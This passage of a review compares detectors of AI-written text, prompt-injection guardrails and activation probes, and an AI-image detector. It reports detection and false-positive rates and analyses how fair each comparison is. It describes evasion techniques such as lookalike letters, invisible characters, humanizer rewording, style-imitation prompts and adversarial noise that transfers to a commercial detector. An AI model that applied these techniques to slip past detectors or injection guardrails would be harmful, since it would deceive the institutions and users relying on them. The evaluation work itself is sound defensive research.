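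The ranking without attacks also depends on which models wrote the texts. Originality.ai detected 85.0% of the generated texts overall and GPTZero detected 66.5%, but GPTZero did better on texts from ChatGPT (99.4% to 98.2%) and GPT-4 (97.1% to 89.9%). GPTZero fell behind mostly on models without chat training, such as the base version of MPT, where it detected 24.8%. Dugan and colleagues infer from this pattern what kind of text GPTZero was trained on. A university concerned mainly with ChatGPT in 2024 would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the overall average about which detector suited it better.

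These results describe the products as they were in early 2024, so they don't show which one to buy now. The reversal between the first and last columns is the more lasting finding.

### The 2025 shared task

Dugan and colleagues warned that developers would specialise in the benchmark's attacks and that inflated scores would return. A public contest, described in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), soon showed how high scores could go when developers knew the test conditions in advance. Nine teams received the code that carries out the attacks and RAID's training data, which covered every kind of text, language model and attack in the test, so only the individual test texts were new to them.

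A team from the contractor Leidos had the best result without attacks, detecting 99.4% of AI texts at a 5% false positive rate. The commercial vendor Pangram detected 99.3%. When the test included attacked texts, both detected 97.7%. Binoculars, which was not trained on RAID, detected 79.0% without attacked texts and 71.3% when they were included.

Pangram entered a version of its detector that it had retrained on the RAID examples the detector got most wrong. Its 97.7% score therefore cannot be compared with the 2024 scores of GPTZero or Originality.ai, which RAID tested as sold. A fair comparison would give the training data to every vendor or to none.

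The 97.7% is also an average over known recipes. With T₁ to T₁₁ for the recipes and T₀ for leaving the text alone, the contest measured

average over j of Pr[s(Tⱼ(x)) > t]

whereas robustness requires the detector to catch every version of a text that the attacker could produce. Even an attacker who can only choose one of the 11 recipes for each text would do better than the average suggests. Pangram missed 8.4% of paraphrased texts, 8.1% of those with lookalike letters, 3.8% of those with synonyms, and about 1% under each of the other recipes and on unaltered texts. If the same texts caused all these misses, this attacker would succeed on 8.4% of them. If each recipe worked on different texts, the misses would add up to about 28%. Pangram's robustness to this very limited attacker therefore lies somewhere between 72% and 92%, and the published averages cannot narrow it further.

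A new type of attack could lower detection rates much more. One team entered detectors that it had not trained on RAID. The better one caught 57.1% of unaltered texts but only 3.0% of texts with lookalike letters. The team's method also differed from the others, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it shows how badly a detector can fail on an attack it wasn't trained for, even one that trained detectors mostly withstand.

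The more recent *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a detection rate of 99.0% on RAID's hidden test at a 5% false positive rate, and 96.6% at 1%. Before scoring a text, the detector replaces lookalike letters with ordinary ones and deletes invisible characters. The paper reports that these steps raised detection from 11% to 97% for lookalike letters and from 1% to 97% for invisible spaces, with no comparable gain on the other kinds of text. The replacement step uses a hand-made table of lookalikes, so an attacker could look for letters missing from the table.

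Mady and colleagues also tried a single fixed threshold on two other benchmarks. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of human-written texts left unflagged, was only 93.1%, even though the detector had trained on data from both benchmarks.

The contest's high scores may come partly from formatting differences between the human and AI text in RAID. The human recipes were in paragraphs, while the AI recipes had numbered steps, and human abstracts had line breaks that AI abstracts lacked. When Dugan and colleagues removed the most obvious of these differences and retrained a simple detector, its score fell from 92.7 to 89.7. They had not yet established whether such differences explain the winning results. They also caution that the contest did not cover unfamiliar language models, prompts that ask for undetectable writing, or the many tools that reword AI text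 to disguise it.

### Comparing detectors under a cap on false positives

The contest used only 200 human texts of each kind, so a 5% false positive rate meant ten wrongly flagged texts and a 0.5% rate would have meant one. Jabarian and Imas used a larger set of human writing to compare detectors at stricter false positive rates. They tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an open RoBERTa-based detector trained on text from GPT-2.

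Their human texts were 1,992 passages from before 2020. About half were excerpts from old novels, and the rest were news, blog posts, résumés, and reviews of products and restaurants. Four language models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote 1,992 matching passages. With every threshold at 0.5, the two error rates were:

| Detector | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed, by language model |
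|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% |

A threshold of 0.5 means something different for each detector, so Jabarian and Imas propose a policy cap. The user first decides on the highest tolerable false positive rate. The tester then adjusts each detector's threshold to stay within that cap and compares how much AI text the detectors miss. A user who cares more about missed AI text can cap that rate instead and compare false positives. Here are the results for two caps on false positives:

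| Detector | Actual FPR, cap 0.5% | AI texts missed | Actual FPR, cap 1% | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.50% | 0.1–0.4% | 1.00% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.55% | 0.8–23.0% | 1.04% | 0.4–13.7% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 100% | 0.71% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 0.50% | over 99% | 1.00% | over 99% |

Jabarian and Imas conclude that only Pangram meets the 0.5% cap without losing its ability to detect AI text. The other three detectors fall short for different reasons. RoBERTa, for example, can meet the cap only by missing nearly all AI text.

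GPTZero gives many texts very similar, extreme scores. About 14 of the 1,992 human passages score so high that GPTZero flags them whether the threshold is 0.1 or 0.9. The tester can either accept these false positives, a rate of 0.71%, or raise the threshold until GPTZero flags nothing. No threshold in between gives a rate of 0.5%, so a 0.5% cap leaves GPTZero with a miss rate of 100%. A cap of 0.75% would have reduced the miss rate to less than 3%.

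Originality.ai slightly exceeded the cap, at 0.55% (about 11 passages) compared with Pangram's 0.50% (ten passages). They differed much more in how much AI text they missed, especially from Claude Opus 4, where Originality.ai missed 23.0% and Pangram missed 0.4%.

The test produced too few false positives to show whether any detector's true rate is above or below 0.5%. Ten false positives in 1,992 passages are compatible with a true rate between about 0.2% and 0.9%, and 14 with a rate between about 0.4% and 1.2%. Jabarian and Imas also set the thresholds on the same passages they used to measure the results, which favours every detector somewhat. They also tried a cap of 0.01%, but 1,992 passages are too few to test it, since a single false positive is already 0.05%. Pangram's low miss rate at every cap is much better evidence in its favour than the fact that it met a cap.

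The study provides little evidence about how commercial detectors compare with open ones in general, because it did not test Binoculars and its only open detector was trained on text from GPT-2, a 2019 model.

Jabarian and Imas ran a separate test on passages of fewer than 50 words. They left out Originality.ai because it did not score some of them. Pangram wrongly flagged at most 2.5% of human texts in any category, and GPTZero at most 3.3%. GPTZero missed up to 44% of AI texts in a category and Pangram up to 22%, but those two figures are for short news items and probably represent four and two texts out of nine. Some of the AI texts may also have been unusually easy to detect, since one of the paper's examples is a refusal from Claude Sonnet 4 to write the passage.

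They also put every AI passage through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewords AI text to make it look human. Across the combinations of language model and genre, Pangram missed at most 5% of the reworded texts, Originality.ai missed 2% to 21%, and GPTZero missed 26% to 77%. GPTZero had missed at most 7% of the original texts in any combination, so a test without a humanizer would have made it look nearly as good as Pangram.

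This attack is realistic but weak. Each text went through one tool once, and nobody revised the texts that a detector caught. Some rewrites would also have been useless to the person submitting them. One reworded news article attributes a bill's defeat to a court case, although the original says only that senators voted it down.

### How low error rates and false accusations fit together

In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the writer Freddie deBoer describes being accused of using AI for part of an old blog post. The accuser had run that section through Pangram, which labelled it 100% AI-written with high confidence. When deBoer repeated the check, he got the same result. He says no language model wrote or edited anything he has published.

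Nobody else can verify this, because the post dates from after ChatGPT's release. But even if deBoer is right, his case does not contradict Jabarian and Imas. Pangram flagged none of their 1,992 human passages at a threshold of 0.5, but by the 3/n rule its true false positive rate on such texts could be as high as 0.15%. At a third of that rate, 0.05%, a service that checks ten million human texts would wrongly flag 5,000 of them.

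People also choose which passages to check. Suppose a detector has a false positive rate of 0.1% per passage, and a blogger has published 1,000 posts with five sections each. If the errors are independent, there is a 99% chance that the detector would flag at least one section, and a hostile reader who checks enough of them will find it. The 0.1% rate is for a passage chosen at random, so it doesn't apply to an accusation about a passage that someone picked because it looked suspicious or because the detector had flagged it.

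The share of flags that are wrong also depends on the base rate. If only one essay in 1,000 is AI-written, a detector that catches 98% of AI essays with a false positive rate of 0.1% will still be wrong about half the time it flags an essay. An institution with an accurate detector can therefore accuse many innocent people, particularly if it treats a flag as proof.

The kind of writing can also change the error rates. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026. It used 495 human passages of about 500 words each, written before 2022 by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. It also had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write two sets of passages. For one set, the models received only a short request on a topic. For the other, they received five passages by a particular author and an instruction to imitate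 the style.

| Detector | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed, short request | AI texts missed, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 (1%) | 32 of 297 (11%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 (0.3%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |

Epoch AI used each product's default verdict and did not set the products to the same false positive rate. This hardly affects the main comparison here, because Originality.ai flagged more human texts than the other two and also missed more of the imitations. A stricter threshold to remove its false positives could only have increased its misses.

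Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were on fiction, where its false positive rate was about 10%. In Jabarian and Imas's earlier study, its overall false positive rate was 0.1% at a threshold of 0.5, and half of the texts were novels. It also missed a much larger share of plainly prompted AI text in that study. The vendor may have since made the detector more likely to flag text as AI-generated, or modern short stories may be harder for it to classify than old novels. The two studies used different versions of the detector and different texts, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

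Pangram's lack of false positives on the 495 human passages is also consistent with deBoer's case. If the passages were all independent, Pangram's actual false positive rate could be as high as 0.6%. But they come from only 99 authors, and if a detector tends to treat all of an author's work alike, the upper limit is closer to 3%.

A simple prompt for an imitation can be enough to evade detection. Pangram caught all of the plainly prompted texts but missed a quarter of the scientific imitations, including 16 of the 33 by Gemini. Counting a verdict of "mixed" human and AI writing as a detection would reduce its overall miss rate on imitations from 10% to 6%. Epoch AI did not try paraphrasing tools or manual editing, and no one adjusted the prompts in response to the detectors. The results therefore don't measure how often the detectors would catch someone determined to evade them.

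### Guardrails and activation probes for prompt injection

For prompt injection, Fomin compared the activation-based classifiers described earlier, known as probes, with several released detectors on the same 18 datasets. Fomin again tested each probe only on a dataset left out of its training. Fomin works at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents.

The comparison included two of Meta's guardrails, which are filters that companies place around a language model. Prompt Guard 2 looks for injections and jailbreaks, and Llama Guard 3 looks mainly for harmful content. The third competitor was Llama-3.1-8B itself, with an instruction to judge whether each prompt was safe. Fomin set the probe's threshold to match the false positive rate of each one in turn. The table gives the results for indirect attacks, in which the injection is inside an email or other material that the AI system processes:

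| Detector | FPR | Indirect attacks caught | Caught by the probe at the same FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 37.3% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 27.4% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 4.4% | 7.1% | 64.9% |

According to the paper's list of contributions, the probes beat all three on indirect attacks at matched false positive rates. But in the detailed results, Prompt Guard 2 caught almost twice as many of these attacks as the probe. It also caught more jailbreaks (48.5% to 20.4%) and more attempts to extract a secret password (100% to 11.5%), while the probe caught more openly harmful requests.

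The probe's detection rate tripled when its false positive rate rose from 0.4% to 3.0%, so the result of comparing detectors at different false positive rates could depend heavily on the thresholds chosen. At its default threshold of 0.5, the probe caught 66.7% of indirect attacks, compared with 37.3% for Prompt Guard 2, but it also flagged 6.8% of benign prompts, 17 times as many as Prompt Guard 2.

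Fomin tested two more detectors, ProtectAI v2 and one from deepset, only at their default settings. In that test, the probe caught 68.0% of indirect attacks and wrongly flagged 6.5% of benign prompts. ProtectAI v2 caught 8.0% of the attacks and flagged 4.2% of benign prompts. The deepset detector caught over 99.9% of the attacks but flagged 82.4% of benign prompts.

### Which of these comparisons are fair

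The comparison with ProtectAI v2 is informative even though Fomin did not match the thresholds. In the matched test, the probe still catches 64.9% of indirect attacks at a false positive rate of 4.4%, close to ProtectAI v2's 4.2%. A small difference in thresholds cannot explain a gap of more than 50 points in detection rate. The deepset result does not support a similar conclusion, because Fomin does not report results at a stricter threshold. The default setting is unusable on these prompts, but a stricter one might have given a useful detector.

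The probe's lead over the judge depends on the wording of the judge's instruction. Fomin tried four versions on a smaller set of prompts. The original caught 11.0% of indirect attacks with a false positive rate of 1.4%. A version with three examples caught 46.0% with a false positive rate of 3.5%, and one that told the model to act as a security analyst caught 93.0% with a false positive rate of 18.9%. The version with examples is the fairest match for the probe because their false positive rates are nearly the same. The probe caught 68.2%, a lead of 22 points, compared with 58 points in the main comparison.

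Llama Guard 3 scored low on indirect attacks partly because detecting them is not its main purpose. At the same false positive rate, it caught 97.4% of openly harmful requests, while the probe caught 63.9%. Neither of Meta's guardrails could represent the descriptions of software tools that an AI agent receives, so Fomin left them out of the test on agents. The other tests required changes to the prompts, such as splitting long ones for Prompt Guard 2, and these changes may have affected the results.

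The probes also have information that the text-only detectors lack. They read 4,096 internal numbers from Llama-3.1-8B, which only someone running the model can access. A company that rents a closed model over the internet cannot attach a probe to it, but it could pay to run a small open model alongside and probe that instead. For such a company, the matched comparison is still a fair test of two ways to screen a prompt, as long as it includes the cost of the second model.

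Training data is harder to equalise. The probe was trained on the other datasets in the collection, including other indirect attacks, while the released detectors were trained on data their developers chose, which may have included some of the test prompts. These differences could bias the comparison towards either the probe or the released detectors.

All the false positive rates were measured on instructions, questions and ordinary emails. An AI agent also reads tables, web pages and the output of software tools, where the rates could be very different, as they were for Prompt Guard 2 in Biswas's tests. A company protecting an agent should repeat the match on its own documents before relying on either column of Fomin's results. Fomin has published the code, which makes this easier.

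Anyone can download Prompt Guard 2, Llama Guard 3, ProtectAI v2 and the deepset detector, so the comparison does not show how a probe would compare with a commercial service whose vendor keeps the model private. It also does not test attackers who adapt to any of the detectors.

### An attack transferred to a commercial image detector

Attackers do not always need access to a closed detector to evade it. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) show this in a benchmark for AI-made images, also called *RAID*, using a fake picture that spread on social media in 2023 and affected the stock market. The commercial detector Sightengine rated the picture fake with 70% confidence. After the researchers added faint noise calculated to fool a different, open detector, Sightengine rated it real with 91% confidence.

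This demonstration used only one image, so it proves that such an attack can work but doesn't show how often it would succeed. The detector was also not very confident in its original verdict, and an image it had rated fake with 99% confidence might have been harder to disguise.

For the benchmark, Eddoubi and colleagues calculated the noise against seven open detectors at once, because changes that fool several detectors are more likely to fool an unfamiliar one. They produced 216,000 altered images and report that such images evade both open and commercial detectors. They saved the images without lossy compression. Social media platforms often apply such compression, which can weaken the attack, so altered images shared there may be easier to detect. They recommend using the benchmark only to show that a detector is not robust, because one that passes could still fail against an attacker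 who studies that detector or uses a different set of substitute detectors.
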